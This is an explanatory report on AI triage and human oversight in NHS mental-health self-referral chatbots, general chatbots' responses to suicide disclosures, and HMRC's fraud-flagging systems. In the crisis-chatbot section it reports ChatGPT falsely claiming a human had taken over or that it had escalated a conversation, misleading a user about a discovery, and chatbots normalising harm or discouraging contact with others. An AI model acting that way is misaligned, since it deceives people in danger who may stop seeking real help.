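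The Liverpool researchers knew of no national target for how soon the assessment should happen. They originally wrote that it would ideally take place within ten days of the referral, but deleted the sentence after NHS England commented on how the report discussed waiting times. Under the existing targets, which cover treatment, 75% of people who go on to have at least two sessions should have the first within six weeks and 95% within 18 weeks. In NICE's survey of 433 people who had used the programme, 64% had waited less than three months for an assessment.

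A crisis alert should shorten the wait for someone using the chatbot at eleven at night, but only once a member of staff reads it. NICE's recommendations don't include a deadline for reading alerts. Staff who monitor alerts overnight could ring back within minutes, but if the service doesn't check them until morning, the person would have only the emergency number until then.

The report may well improve the eventual conversation. Mircea and colleagues surveyed 131 practitioners at nine services. The practitioners felt better about assessments when they had Limbic's information, and found them easier and less mentally taxing. However, at least one author is affiliated with Limbic, and the practitioners knew which referrals came through the tool.

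Some services may instead use the information to shorten the conversation. NICE expects that any time saved will not reduce the time a clinician spends with the person. But one service using Wysa's tool booked 91% of people who answered all the clinical questions into 30-minute assessments rather than its standard 60-minute ones.

### What NICE allowed

In *Digital front door technologies to gather service user information* (HTE30, July 2025), NICE allowed the NHS to use both tools as options for people aged 16 and over. This was an early value assessment, a provisional judgement on a promising technology while evidence is still limited. Services may pay for the tools from core NHS funds for three years. NICE made no recommendation about a third tool, AskFirst, because its maker supplied no information and the reviewers found none.

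According to NICE's *Resource impact summary report* (2025), the permission applies only if the companies are generating the evidence NICE asked for and the tools have regulatory approval, including under NHS England's criteria for digital technology. The companies must also report to NICE every year, and NICE can revise or withdraw the guidance if they don't. NICE will review the evidence after the three years.

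NICE wants evidence on how good the collected information is, how it affects clinicians' decisions, and whether it saves administrative work and time. It also wants more user feedback and better figures for costs such as training and safety checks. Licences cost between £1.39 and £6.59 per referral, so saving a few minutes at each assessment would cover them.

NICE's committee concluded that the tools were low risk to use while companies gather more evidence, partly because the software doesn't make clinical judgements independently, users reported high satisfaction, and people can still apply in other ways. These are reasonable grounds for a trial period, but they mostly concern the tools' design. The Liverpool researchers found no evidence that quantified potential harms, which doesn't mean that harms are rare.

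The committee also noted a lack of evidence about people who couldn't get into the service or were sent elsewhere. Clinical experts told it that turning people away without an assessment went against the manual, and the companies replied that their tools do not automatically exclude anyone. However, Limbic Access can direct people to other services because of their age, their GP's location or a crisis. At one service, it did so in 664 cases, compared with 3,301 referrals in total. The clinician who reported this saw it as a benefit that nobody had to read those cases. Many of those people may just have lived in the wrong area, but it would still be useful to know how many were in crisis and whether they reached anyone.

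In the scope for its assessment of these tools, NICE said that services should always offer people another way to apply, tell them when they are using AI, and let them keep the details of their problems for the clinician if they prefer. NICE took a softer position in its final guidance, where it called the tools options and reasoned that people are unlikely to be at a disadvantage if services keep several methods of referral. But some services already offer Wysa's tool as the only way to refer oneself online. In NICE's survey, 82% of respondents were willing to use a digital tool before their assessment, but some found it hard to discuss symptoms that way and wanted to talk to a professional in person.

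### The evidence that more people apply

The largest published study of Limbic Access, by Habicht and colleagues (2024), appeared in *Nature Medicine* as *Closing the accessibility gap to mental health treatment with a personalized self-referral chatbot*. According to NICE, the researchers compared referral numbers at 28 services before and after some of the services introduced the chatbot. The comparison covered about 129,400 people. The researchers also analysed written feedback from 42,332 chatbot users. A separate study by Rollwage and colleagues covered 64,862 patients at nine services.

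Referrals rose more at services that had introduced the chatbot, especially among groups that the programme has struggled to reach. They rose by 39% among Asian people, compared with 8% at services without it, and by 40% among Black people, compared with 4%. Among non-binary people they rose by 179%, compared with a fall of 5%, though these percentages are probably based on small numbers.

The researchers did not assign the chatbot to services at random, so the services that introduced it may have been trying harder to attract patients in other ways. To allow for this, the researchers repeated the analysis with services matched on recovery rates, waiting times and referral make-up. The findings also call for caution because most of the researchers who published studies of Limbic have ties to the company, as NICE's committee pointed out. Rollwage and colleagues state that some of them developed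 and commercialised the tool.

The study tested an older version of Limbic Access. Until January 2023, the chatbot used no machine learning and asked everyone a preset list of questions. The comparison therefore supports letting people apply through a chat window, but it is weak evidence for the AI that Limbic has added since.

In the study's written feedback, about 9% of users said the absence of a person was a good thing. In a separate Limbic survey of 17,931 users, 94.3% called the process helpful, while 0.8%, or about 140 people, called it unhelpful and wrote that they needed immediate human attention. The route to a clinician may matter most to this group. Most of this feedback comes from people who had finished the referral.

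### How many flags are correct

A risk check can flag someone who is not at risk (a false positive) or miss someone who is (a false negative). Its sensitivity is the share of people at risk whom it flags, and its specificity is the share of people not at risk whom it leaves unflagged. Both can be high even when most flags are false positives.

Suppose that 200 of 10,000 people who apply are at acute risk, and that a detector has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. The detector is invented, but the number of applicants is realistic, since an average service received 11,801 referrals in 2023/24. The detector flags 180 of the 200 people at risk and misses 20. It also flags 10% of the other 9,800, which is 980 people. Staff receive 1,160 flags, about 22 a week over a year, and only 180 of them, or about 16%, are correct. The general formula is:

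Share of flags that are correct = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [(sensitivity × base rate) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

The base rate is the share of all applicants who are at risk, here 2%. The formula gives 0.018 ÷ (0.018 + 0.098), or 0.155. Most flags are wrong because people who are not at risk outnumber those who are by 49 to one, so a small error rate among them produces many false alarms. If 1,000 of the 10,000 were at risk, half of the same detector's flags would be correct.

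Overall accuracy is a poor measure here because a detector that never flagged anyone would classify 98% of these applicants correctly but miss all 200 people in danger.

Whoever sets up the detector can choose how readily it flags someone. For example, the last PHQ-9 question has four possible answers, from "not at all" to "nearly every day". Flagging every answer except "not at all" will catch more people in danger than flagging only "nearly every day", but it will also flag many more people who have had a passing dark thought. Similarly, a service that acts on any one of several warning signs will flag more people than one that waits for two to agree.

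The next table applies three invented thresholds to the same 10,000 people and assumes that a clinician spends 15 minutes on each flag.

| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | People found | People missed | False alarms | Correct flags | Clinicians' time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 70% | 98% | 140 | 60 | 196 | 42% | 84 hours |
| Middle | 90% | 90% | 180 | 20 | 980 | 16% | 290 hours |
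| Low | 98% | 70% | 196 | 4 | 2,940 | 6% | 784 hours |

Lowering the threshold from high to middle finds 40 more people and takes about five hours of clinicians' time for each. Lowering it from middle to low finds another 16, at about 31 hours each. A missed person may die, while a needless call does little harm and may even be welcome to someone who is unhappy but safe. This is a reason to set the threshold low. But at the lowest setting, nearly a third of all applicants are flagged, and staff working through the list in order may reach the person in danger too late. The right setting depends on how many clinicians are free to respond.

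A service would need to know its own tool's sensitivity and specificity to make this choice. NICE's committee discussed measuring both, but for how well assessments identify a person's condition. Its list of missing evidence doesn't include how many people in danger the chatbots flag or miss, unless "quality of the information collected" is read broadly enough to cover that.

### Where this design can fail

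People in danger often don't say so plainly. Someone may write that their family would manage better without them, which contains no obvious risk phrase, then answer "not at all" when asked directly about suicide because they are ashamed or afraid of what will happen next. A clinician on the telephone might notice the hesitation and ask again. The software can also wrongly flag someone who mentions a relative's suicide, because it detects the word without the context.

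NICE's papers contain little evidence on this point. One expert with experience of the programme was concerned about how the AI manages "risky utterances", but gave no figures. The Liverpool researchers warned that chatbots may misread people from different linguistic backgrounds, and a clinician whose service uses Limbic Access complained that it was not available in other languages. Natural language processing may handle indirect wording better than a list of phrases. A company could test this by comparing the tool's flags with what clinicians later found about the same people, including those the tool did not flag.

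Other people leave before the question about danger appears. Where Wysa's tool was the only way to apply online, people completed the basic details in 117,416 of 128,741 referrals, or 91.2%. In the other 11,325, they stopped before the clinical questions. Some of them probably found out they were not eligible or came back another day. With Limbic Access, anyone who skips the optional clinical part also skips the PHQ-9, including its last question.

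These losses may not be random. Some Limbic users found the clinical questions emotionally difficult or too "heavy" to complete, and 12 of 32 former patients thought the list was long. The Liverpool researchers also expected people with low motivation, which is common in depression, to be more likely to give up. A detector can't flag someone who leaves early, so if 20 of the 200 people at risk in the example do, a detector with 90% sensitivity finds 162 of the other 180, or 81% of everyone at risk. NICE's draft plan for gathering evidence does at least include dropout rates and people's reasons for not using the tools.

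The last failure can happen even when the chatbot recognises the danger and directs the person to the emergency services. The person has to leave the chat, make the call, perhaps wait in a queue, and explain again what they have just typed, because the chatbot's report goes to the local Talking Therapies service and not to whoever answers the phone. Someone who chose the chatbot because they find it hard to talk to people may not ring at all. Participants in the 2022 study had asked for an automatic transfer to a human in this situation, but the chatbot gives only a telephone number. Unless someone at the service reads the crisis alert and calls back, the person may not reach a human.

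## When a person in crisis is talking to a chatbot

Someone who mentions suicide to an NHS triage chatbot is writing to a tool that reports to a mental health service. Many people in distress instead use general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, where no clinician receives their messages. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Based on OpenAI's data, NPR (2026) reports that more than a million people discuss suicide or self-harm with ChatGPT each week.

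Chatbots detect and respond to risk in different and often opaque ways, according to Partnership on AI (2026), a non-profit coalition that includes AI companies. OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, have published accounts of what their chatbots do.

### What can follow a disclosure

The least intrusive response is for the chatbot to carry on talking. The language model still writes the reply, so the company that trained it has largely decided in advance how it will respond, and the user may not notice any change. OpenAI says it trains ChatGPT to refuse to give instructions for self-harm, to calm the conversation and to point people towards help. However, ITZine's *Теперь ChatGPT может вовремя помочь предотвратить трагедию*, a Russian summary of OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), reports that OpenAI admitted ChatGPT sometimes stopped referring people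 to helplines properly in long conversations.

A chatbot can also show crisis numbers, such as 988 in the United States or the Samaritans' 116 123 in the UK and Ireland. Anthropic says that on Claude's website, a small AI model scans conversations for signs of risk and triggers a banner. The banner may also appear when someone is writing fiction about suicide or asking how to help a friend. It makes sense to show it readily, because a novelist who sees it unnecessarily loses very little.

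People in crisis may not call the helplines that chatbots recommend. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) draws on written accounts from 53 American adults who had turned to AI in a mental health crisis. None reported contacting a helpline afterwards, even when the chatbot kept recommending one. One respondent grew frustrated with the repeated advice and went to sleep. Only four of the 53 described active suicidal thoughts, and the researchers recruited people who already used AI, so other people may be more likely to call. However, 20% of respondents went on to seek professional care and 18% talked to a friend, relative or other peer.

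An offer to connect lets the user press a button instead of copying down a number. When Common Sense Media (2026), an American non-profit that rates technology for families, tested Claude, the chatbot offered a call or text to 988 directly from the platform, and kept to this when testers pushed back or changed the subject. The user decides whether to accept, and the person who answers works for a crisis service, not for Anthropic. But some people fear what a helpline will do. In *Beyond the Single Turn* (Tang, Qian and colleagues, 2026), one chatbot user told interviewers that 988 had checked her location on an earlier call, and that she worried about police arriving for a welfare check.

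Since May 2026, ChatGPT has also been able to alert a friend or relative. An adult user can name one other adult, who has a week to accept the role (OpenAI, *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT*, 2026). If automated monitoring later detects talk of self-harm that suggests serious danger, ChatGPT tells the user that OpenAI may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. OpenAI's staff then review the case. If they share the concern, the contact receives a short message with the general reason and a request to check in, but no transcript.

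This feature does nothing for anyone who hasn't set it up. NPR's reporter and several other users had never seen ChatGPT mention it, and a colleague who opened a new account saw nothing about it. When the colleague asked about it by voice, ChatGPT suggested she might be thinking of another app. OpenAI told NPR that the feature did not yet work in voice mode and that ChatGPT "may" suggest it to a distressed user who is typing. The company said adoption was good but gave no figures.

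Even a willing contact may be asleep or part of the problem. In 40% of the accounts Ajmani and colleagues collected, the crisis began with something painful involving another person. One respondent's only support was the boyfriend they were having difficulties with.

The staff who approve an alert learn more than the contact does, because they may read the conversation itself. OpenAI's help page *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* says the conversation goes to these reviewers only after the user has received the warning. OpenAI describes them as a small, specially trained team that tries to finish each review in under an hour, though an hour is a long time in a crisis. The reviewers are humans in the loop in the broad sense, but they have to judge the danger from text, and OpenAI describes no way for the user to talk to them. OpenAI tells users that the feature is not an emergency service and they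 shouldn't rely on it alone.

The most intrusive response is for the company to contact emergency services itself, in which case the user may not learn of the decision until responders arrive. In August 2025, according to ITZine, OpenAI might pass serious threats against other people to the police after staff review, but it excluded suicide cases out of respect for users' privacy. That autumn its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it might be reasonable to call the authorities when a young person was seriously discussing suicide and the company couldn't reach the parents. ConsumerAffairs' *OpenAI adds new safeguards to ChatGPT amid rising mental-health concerns* noted that no written policy existed at that point. For adults, OpenAI's announcement of the trusted contact feature says that ChatGPT encourages users to contact emergency services where appropriate, but it doesn't describe OpenAI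 making the call.

### What people with suicidal thoughts prefer

*I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026) asked people with recent mental health problems how a chatbot should respond to such a disclosure. The researchers first filtered 3.3 million Reddit posts down to 2,008 that seemed to combine AI use with severe distress. They drew up a list of themes from 230 posts and used it to write a survey. They often disagreed about which theme a passage belonged to, so the Reddit work is better as a source of questions than as a measurement.

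They then surveyed 202 American adults through Prolific who had used a chatbot for emotional support in the past year. Just over half (51.5%) had wished to be dead or thought of killing themselves during that year, including 37.1% who had active thoughts of suicide. About a tenth had stayed in a psychiatric hospital. Most (71.3%) were in therapy, on psychiatric medication or both.

Their most common reason for turning to AI was that they did not want to burden or worry another person (62.4%). More than half (53.0%) feared being judged or misunderstood, while about 30% each said that professional help cost too much or wasn't available soon enough. About one in five (21.3%) feared what might happen if they told a professional. One participant said nobody would be able to look after their husband, who has Alzheimer's disease, during a hospital stay.

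Participants also read eight short accounts of using AI for support and rated how closely each matched their own experience. The accounts described habits rather than emergencies, such as using AI to prepare for therapy or growing attached to a chatbot while on a waiting list. No account resonated with a majority. People with suicidal thoughts in the past year identified more closely with the four accounts based on Reddit posts, especially one about AI as a companion, which they rated 3.29 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.50 among other participants.

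Only one question concerned an emergency. Participants imagined someone telling a chatbot that they were thinking about killing themselves and that part of them wanted to do it. They then ranked six responses from most to least appropriate.

| Response | Type |
|---|---|
| Acknowledge the person, then show standard crisis resources | Resources or handover |
| Show standard crisis resources immediately | Resources or handover |
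| Connect the person to a human immediately | Resources or handover |
| Ask a few questions about safety and context, then give tailored resources or next steps | Engagement |
| Ask what help the person wants, and keep talking while offering options | Engagement |
| Continue the conversation, and give resources only on request or if immediate danger becomes clear | Engagement |

Acknowledgement followed by crisis resources ranked first overall. People were divided on immediate connection to a human, which 21.8% ranked first and 24.8% ranked last. If they had ranked the responses at random, about 17% would have put it in each position.

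The researchers also calculated a score from each person's average ranks for the two types of response. It runs from +3, for someone who ranked all three resource or handover responses above the others, to −3, for someone who ranked all three below the others. The average was +1.30 among people who had not had suicidal thoughts in the past year and +0.54 among those who had. Among people with two or more markers of risk, it was +0.07.

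The paper concludes that the people who may most need escalation want it least. This fairly describes the trend, but a score of +0.07 means the people at highest risk were on average almost indifferent, not opposed. The score also combines crisis line numbers with handover to a human, so some of the decline could come from people who are tired of seeing a number they already know. One of the "engagement" responses also ends in tailored next steps, which might include a conversation with a person.

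Everyone in the sample had already chosen to confide in AI, so it leaves out people who would confide only in a human. The question was also hypothetical, like those in the British study, and was about an imagined stranger.

Other answers in the survey suggest that it matters whom the chatbot encourages people to contact. Chatbots had suggested professional or crisis support to most participants (89.1%), but this had no detectable association with whether they contacted a professional. Participants who had received a suggestion to contact a friend, relative or peer had about twice the odds of contacting someone they trusted (odds ratio 2.00, 95% confidence interval 1.34 to 3.49). The suggestions may not have caused the contact, since people already thinking of ringing a friend may have steered the chat that way.

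Staying in the conversation also carries risks. Three quarters of participants often found the chatbot helpful, but 54.0% said one had at some point normalised harmful behaviour, discouraged them from talking to others or reinforced an unfounded belief. Of the 107 participants who considered it very important that AI help them stay safe from suicidal or self-harm urges, 61% said it usually did. Among the 21 people who had been in a psychiatric hospital in the past year, 90.5% reported at least one of the harmful behaviours. This group was also the least eager to move from the chatbot to crisis services, so their reluctance is poor evidence that continuing the conversation is safe.

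### A human you ask for and a human who is summoned

The two studies described different kinds of contact with a human, which may explain why these results seem to contradict the 2022 British study. Participants in that study overwhelmingly wanted a mental health chatbot to let them reach a human, immediately if necessary, but they were mostly describing a human they could ask for. The user would decide when to talk, have some idea of who would answer and be able to end the call. The American survey asked about "immediately" connecting someone to a human, without saying who the human was or whether the person could decline. A participant could have pictured a kind counsellor or a police officer. The participant whose husband has Alzheimer's might only have a conversation with a counsellor, but a police officer might take her to hospital, leaving him without care.

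One Reddit user in the study, whose words the researchers paraphrased, wondered whether triggering all of a chatbot's safety protocols would bring a human to intervene. The user also asked whether there was a way to reach a person by phone without going to such an extreme.

The distinction does not explain everything, because the British participants also wanted the software to transfer people automatically when it could not support them adequately. The difference here probably comes from who was answering. People who have never had suicidal thoughts imagine someone else in danger and think of rescue, while those who have had them may think about what follows, such as frightened relatives, a hospital ward or losing control over who knows. The American scores fit this explanation, since people without recent suicidal thoughts were by far the keenest on resources and handover. A survey could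 test it by varying who the human is and whether the user can refuse.

### Acting without consent

The strongest reason to escalate without consent is that death is irreversible and a suicidal person's wishes may not be settled. One clinician told Ajmani and colleagues that people often contemplate suicide and getting help at the same time. If part of the person wants help, keeping their secret may not respect their wishes.

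Mental health professionals already accept limits on confidentiality for this reason. One whom Tang and colleagues interviewed tells all her patients that she must act to keep them safe if she becomes very concerned that they will kill themselves, so they know this before they decide what to tell her. Chatbot users often don't know what the company will do, and some assume the worst. Another interviewee told a chatbot how alcohol affected him as he aged, and it refused to give medical advice. He no longer felt that the chatbot was on his side, and he wondered what would happen to the information.

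This is also the main argument against escalation without consent. Many people confide in a chatbot because it can't send anyone to their door. If it could, some would say less, or nothing, and the company would lose its chance to help them. The 21.3% who feared telling a professional have already avoided confiding in one for this reason. None of these studies compared what people disclose with and without the possibility of escalation, so the number who would also avoid a chatbot that could escalate is unknown.

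Mistakes add to the case against it, because most flags are likely to be false alarms, as with the triage tools. An unnecessary banner does little harm, but an unnecessary police visit can be frightening and may put someone off seeking help again. Ajmani and colleagues also point out that acts related to suicide carry legal penalties in many places outside the United States, and that even within the country, leaked crisis data could affect someone's job or benefits.

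Some clinicians in Tang's study wanted chatbots to assess risk in stages, as they do themselves, asking how firm and immediate a person's intention is before choosing a response. Another warned that a depressed person might take an abrupt refusal to mean that even the AI does not want to help. Ajmani and colleagues interviewed 16 clinicians, advocates and researchers, who favoured using the conversation to prepare people for human contact, for instance by helping them think of someone supportive. The team based its own proposal on this view, but accepts that the proposal may not suit someone who needs immediate escalation.

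Getting consent in advance avoids part of the dispute. Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who runs a suicide prevention charity, told NPR that people in her focus groups wanted to choose a trusted contact while they were thinking clearly. Holly Wilcox of Johns Hopkins University would ideally offer the trusted contact feature to everyone before an emergency. Jennifer Lockman, a psychologist at the University of Alabama, was more doubtful about the feature for people who have never told anyone about their suicidal thoughts, because they often believe they are a burden. She welcomed it as another chance for human support, but wants to see research before she believes it saves lives.

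Advance consent also requires the user to have someone to name. In the American survey, 40.1% said they had turned to AI because they had no one they trusted to talk to. AI was the only source of support for 16.3%, and 70% of that group had had suicidal thoughts in the past year. For these people, a company could at least follow the clinicians' practice by explaining at the start what it will do, asking before it acts, and acting without consent only when the danger is immediate. Users would probably welcome the explanation, since they rated openness about the limits of privacy more important than warmth.

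### When there is no human to reach

All of these arrangements work only if a human is available. In March 2023, the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity, told its helpline staff, who had recently voted to unionise, that it would close the helpline. It planned to keep offering Tessa, a chatbot that researchers had designed to deliver a scripted programme for preventing eating disorders. At the end of May, before the helpline was due to close, NEDA withdrew Tessa because it had given users weight-loss advice, which can be dangerous for people with these illnesses. The company that operated Tessa had added generative AI to the original script.

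Tessa's advice attracted most of the attention, but the loss of the helpline would have mattered even if the chatbot had worked perfectly. A prevention programme can teach someone to question their thoughts about food, but it can't replace a helpline when that person is in crisis. After the closure, NEDA had no helpline staff a chatbot could transfer anyone to.

A chatbot can also claim that a human is present when none is. In November 2025, CNN reported on Zane Shamblin, a 23-year-old Texan who had died by suicide that July and whose parents were suing OpenAI. According to the report, ChatGPT told him it was letting a trained human take over the conversation. When he asked whether it could really do that, it replied that it couldn't and that the message appeared automatically.

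Allan Brooks, a Canadian, spent three weeks in 2025 convinced by ChatGPT that he had made a great mathematical discovery. When he realised he had been misled, ChatGPT told him that it had escalated the conversation to OpenAI for review. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who studied the transcript, found that ChatGPT could not do this, and OpenAI confirmed this to him.

A chatbot's false claim that a human is stepping in can do more harm than an honest refusal, because someone who believes that help is coming may stop looking for it. Varadarajan and colleagues list false claims of live human monitoring and false promises of confidentiality among the harmful behaviours in their Reddit themes. A language model can produce the sentence "a human is taking over" whether or not any software exists to alert one. It can also wrongly deny that such software exists, as when ChatGPT told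 NPR's producer that it could see no trusted contact feature. A company can reduce the risk of false handover claims by having the software that makes the connection announce the handover instead of the language model, and only after a person has answered.

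## How HMRC flags suspected fraud, and where officials come in

Unlike a distressed chatbot user, who may have no human to reach, a taxpayer under suspicion has an HMRC official assigned to the case, but that official may form a view before the two have spoken. HMRC carried out 306,000 compliance checks (its usual name for compliance enquiries) in the year to March 2026, according to its *Annual Report and Accounts 2025 to 2026* (2026). Its Fraud Investigation Service opened about 8,600 new investigations in the same year. Most checks therefore fall well short of a fraud case, though someone opening the first letter may still fear one.

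### From a bank's records to an official's desk

Suppose a part-time bookkeeper inherits £80,000 and puts it in a savings account. HMRC's records still show her modest wages, but her bank now reports far more interest than savings from those wages could earn.

HMRC gets this data from many sources. People file returns, employers report wages, and card payment processors report businesses' takings. For 2024, HMRC received information on over 11 million financial accounts from 104 foreign jurisdictions. It also buys data from credit reference agencies. Since January 2026, British cryptoasset businesses have had to collect details of their users' transactions for an annual report to HMRC. Members of the public sent it 170,992 allegations about other people's taxes last year.

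HMRC links these records using Connect, a system it launched in 2010. In a letter to a House of Commons committee, quoted in the magazine Taxation, HMRC said Connect cross-matches a billion items from its own records and other sources. The system can reveal hidden relationships between people and organisations, and anomalies between bank interest, property income and "other lifestyle indicators". Connect cut the time analysts needed to piece this information together from weeks to minutes, according to Civil Service Quarterly's *Fighting crime with better data* (2015). Card payment data, for example, helped staff trace "ghost" businesses that HMRC had no record of.

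HMRC says it doesn't use Connect to read people's emails or browser histories or to monitor social media, according to the accountancy firm GHLD's *Connect boosts HMRC compliance yield* (2025). This should reassure the participants in the 2022 study, most of whom thought it unfair to use social media posts. But the assurance is about Connect, and may not cover everything an investigator might look at later.

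Once the records are linked, a rule or a statistical model has to pick out the mismatches that matter. HMRC says in its guidance that a large VAT refund claim from a business with low turnover, for example, may prompt a compliance check. A simple rule could catch that, while a model could combine many small oddities into a score and flag anyone whose score passes a threshold. HMRC says only that it uses AI and advanced analytics to highlight returns that may contain inaccuracies, and that this remains one of the main ways it finds cases to investigate.

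The table shows what happens to the bookkeeper at each stage of the process. Entries containing "probably" are inferred from how such systems usually work. The other entries are based on what HMRC and its suppliers have published.

| Step | Does a person act? | What that person can see | What the bookkeeper knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting data | Probably not case by case | Probably nothing about her | What she filed, but probably not everything HMRC holds |
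| Linking records | No, Connect does this | Nothing yet | Nothing |
| Scoring mismatches | Probably only when designing the rules or models | Probably test results and totals | Nothing |
| Choosing whom to check | Probably an official | The linked records and, under new contracts, a risk score | Nothing |
| Opening the check | A compliance officer | Probably the same records | What HMRC wants to check and why, and how to contact the officer |
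| Hearing her answer | The same officer | The records, her explanation and her documents | What the officer has asked for |
| Deciding | A trained caseworker | Everything gathered during the check | The result and how to challenge it |

If the officer finds nothing wrong, HMRC should end the check as quickly as possible. If the taxpayer owes tax, HMRC can amend the return or issue an assessment, charge interest and perhaps add a penalty. In fraud cases that HMRC handles without a prosecution, penalties can reach 200% of the tax.

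Participants in the 2022 study wanted HMRC to name the specific information behind a flag. HMRC promises to explain what it wants to check and why, but it could do that without mentioning the bank's report or the software. HMRC also has the right to check any return, so a letter doesn't prove that a computer flagged the recipient.

### What outsiders can and cannot know

Most of the published figures about Connect are sums of money. ifa's *HMRC Connect* reports that Connect had helped bring in £4.6 billion, a figure the law firm Pinsent Masons obtained through a freedom of information request. More recently, HMRC credited AI and advanced analytics of all kinds with protecting or recovering £10 billion. These totals don't show how many people HMRC flagged wrongly, or how many flags officials discarded before sending a letter. As with the triage chatbots, most flags could be false alarms even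 if the system is fairly accurate.

Even the number of cases that begin with Connect is unclear. GHLD puts it at 540,000 for 2024/25, but HMRC's figures imply only about 316,000 compliance checks that year. The larger number may include lighter contacts, such as letters inviting people to correct a return.

The government has a public register where departments are supposed to describe the algorithms they use. In March 2026 it held 125 records, of which 11 mentioned fraud, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government lacks ambition to fight tax fraud, says PAC* (2026). Only two of the 11 were new that year, both filed by the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee said the department in charge had admitted that some expected records were missing.

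HMRC has a good reason to keep some details secret, since someone who knows the threshold for a flag can stay just below it. The committee accepted that HMRC should not reveal enough to help criminals evade detection. But HMRC could publish the share of flags that turn out to be wrong without revealing any of its rules, and that figure would be more useful to an innocent taxpayer than the total amount recovered.

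### The Quantexa contract

In May 2026 the London data company Quantexa announced a ten-year, £175 million contract to connect HMRC's scattered data and prepare it for wider use of AI. The ten years seem to include an optional extension, because HMRC told Bloomberg Tax that the contract runs to March 2034 and can continue for up to two more years (*HMRC Gives Quantexa £175 Million for Tax System, AI Upgrades*, 2026). The software will combine HMRC's data with outside sources to find fraud and honest mistakes, and to trace legitimate payments that people made under the wrong reference number. Quantexa's announcement (2026) doesn't mention Connect, so it is unclear whether the new software will replace it or work alongside it.

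Quantexa told the BBC that people will still check its findings and that the technology is there to "support human decision-making, not replace it", according to Engadget's *The UK's tax authority is turning to AI to help identify fraud*. In its own announcement, however, the company describes a platform for "augmented and automated decision-making". Horton (2026) reports in *HMRC signs £175m Quantexa deal to build “sovereign” AI and data platform* that, according to Quantexa, automated decisions would still involve human oversight.

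These statements are compatible only if "check" can also mean a periodic audit. A taxpayer would probably assume that an official reads every flag before a letter goes out, but Quantexa's wording doesn't commit HMRC to that.

According to City AM's *Quantexa chief says £175m HMRC deal will ‘protect taxpayers’ money’*, Quantexa's chief executive, Vishal Marria, also promised that the system would be auditable and that HMRC could explain its results in legal proceedings. That should help an investigator and eventually a tribunal, but it will help the bookkeeper only if HMRC gives her the explanation while she can still use it.

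Salesforce announced a second contract in October 2026. It says Quantexa's tools will give caseworkers real-time risk scores, and that trained HMRC staff will oversee every taxpayer decision (Ingham, 2026, *HMRC hands Salesforce 15-year contract to bring AI into tax services*). Salesforce's software will sort incoming queries and send complex ones to specialists, so someone with an unusual problem will depend on the software to identify it as unusual.

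### When the harm begins before the conversation

HMRC promises that AI "never replaces human judgement" and that experienced, trained caseworkers always make the final decisions. But opening a check, or holding back a payment while it runs, is not obviously a final decision, and either can hurt someone who has done nothing wrong.

Mike McMahon, the Independent Adjudicator who reviews complaints about HMRC, gives the example of someone who fills in a form to claim the Marriage Allowance, a tax break for some couples. HMRC decides to carry out a compliance check, and the claimant has to wait for it to finish and then for the money. McMahon has seen this go quickly in some cases and take months in others. Even if the official carrying out the check is careful and fair, the claimant still goes without the money, as some families did when HMRC suspended their Child Benefit in 2025.

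The harm to the bookkeeper begins with the letter. She may lose sleep or pay an accountant before she has explained anything. If the officer had only the records the software used, he or she could confirm that the bookkeeper's interest had jumped but couldn't see why.

HMRC's own audits suggest that human casework has weaknesses too. A team independent of the caseworkers reviewed 400 settled cases last year and found that only 83 met all of HMRC's standards. In most of the others, the failings had no financial effect on the taxpayer, but in 15 cases HMRC had charged too much tax. Contact with the taxpayer was among the weakest areas, with an average score of 68%, and 53 cases fell short on respecting people's rights, which includes telling them about their safeguards. The audit covered checks whether or not they began with a flag. It gives some support to the 2022 participants' doubt that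 an investigator would spot every error.

The officer may also end up reading less of what a taxpayer sends. HMRC is designing tools that will give caseworkers quick summaries of cases and search large sets of documents for them. Such a tool could find the bookkeeper's probate letter in a thick file, but it could also leave the letter out of the summary, so that the officer never reads her explanation.

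### Whom a taxpayer can reach

The most useful person to reach is the officer named on the letter, who has the file and can end the check. A taxpayer can contact this officer, write to argue that the check should stop, or ask for more time. An accountant, friend or relative can speak for the taxpayer, and nobody has to agree to a meeting. But HMRC has more power than the taxpayer. If someone doesn't provide what the officer has asked for, HMRC can formally demand it and charge a penalty for refusal. It also takes cooperation into account when it sets other penalties.

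HMRC's general helplines are easier to find, but the guidance directs people with questions about a check to their own officer, so a helpline adviser probably can't settle the matter. HMRC answered 85.1% of attempts to speak to an adviser last year, up from 71.5%, after an average wait of 12 minutes 35 seconds. It doesn't aim for 100% because the staff needed for the busiest weeks would have too little to do in other weeks. Only 55.5% of callers were satisfied with the response, according to an accountancy firm's press release published in IFA Magazine as *HMRC pays £1.7m in response to complaints last year*.

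After a decision that carries a right of appeal, the taxpayer usually has 30 days to send the officer new information, ask for a review or appeal to a tribunal. They can also ask for mediation or make a complaint. The table gives HMRC's figures for 2025/26.

| Route | Who considers the case | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New information | The same officer | 30 days to send it | HMRC's report gives no figure |
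| Statutory review | A different HMRC officer | 30 days to ask | HMRC cancelled or changed 33% of 5,755 decisions |
| Mediation | An HMRC mediator, with both sides | HMRC aims to finish within four months | HMRC accepted 559 of 1,563 applications, and 89% of closed cases ended in a resolution |
| First-tier Tribunal | An independent tribunal | 30 days to appeal | HMRC won 92% of 2,910 decisions, at least in substantial part |
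| Complaint | HMRC, then the Adjudicator | HMRC took 40 days on average to respond | HMRC received 87,353 new complaints |

### What a challenge achieves

Reviews are more effective than someone might expect from the tribunal figures. HMRC changed or cancelled a third of the decisions it reviewed last year, up from 27% the year before. The reviewing officers mostly work under HMRC's legal group and took no part in the original decision. HMRC says they check decisions against the law, guidance and usual practice, which they could do without speaking to the taxpayer. A review may therefore correct an error and still leave the person feeling that nobody listened. Mediation is more like a conversation, usually by video, but HMRC turns away many applicants.

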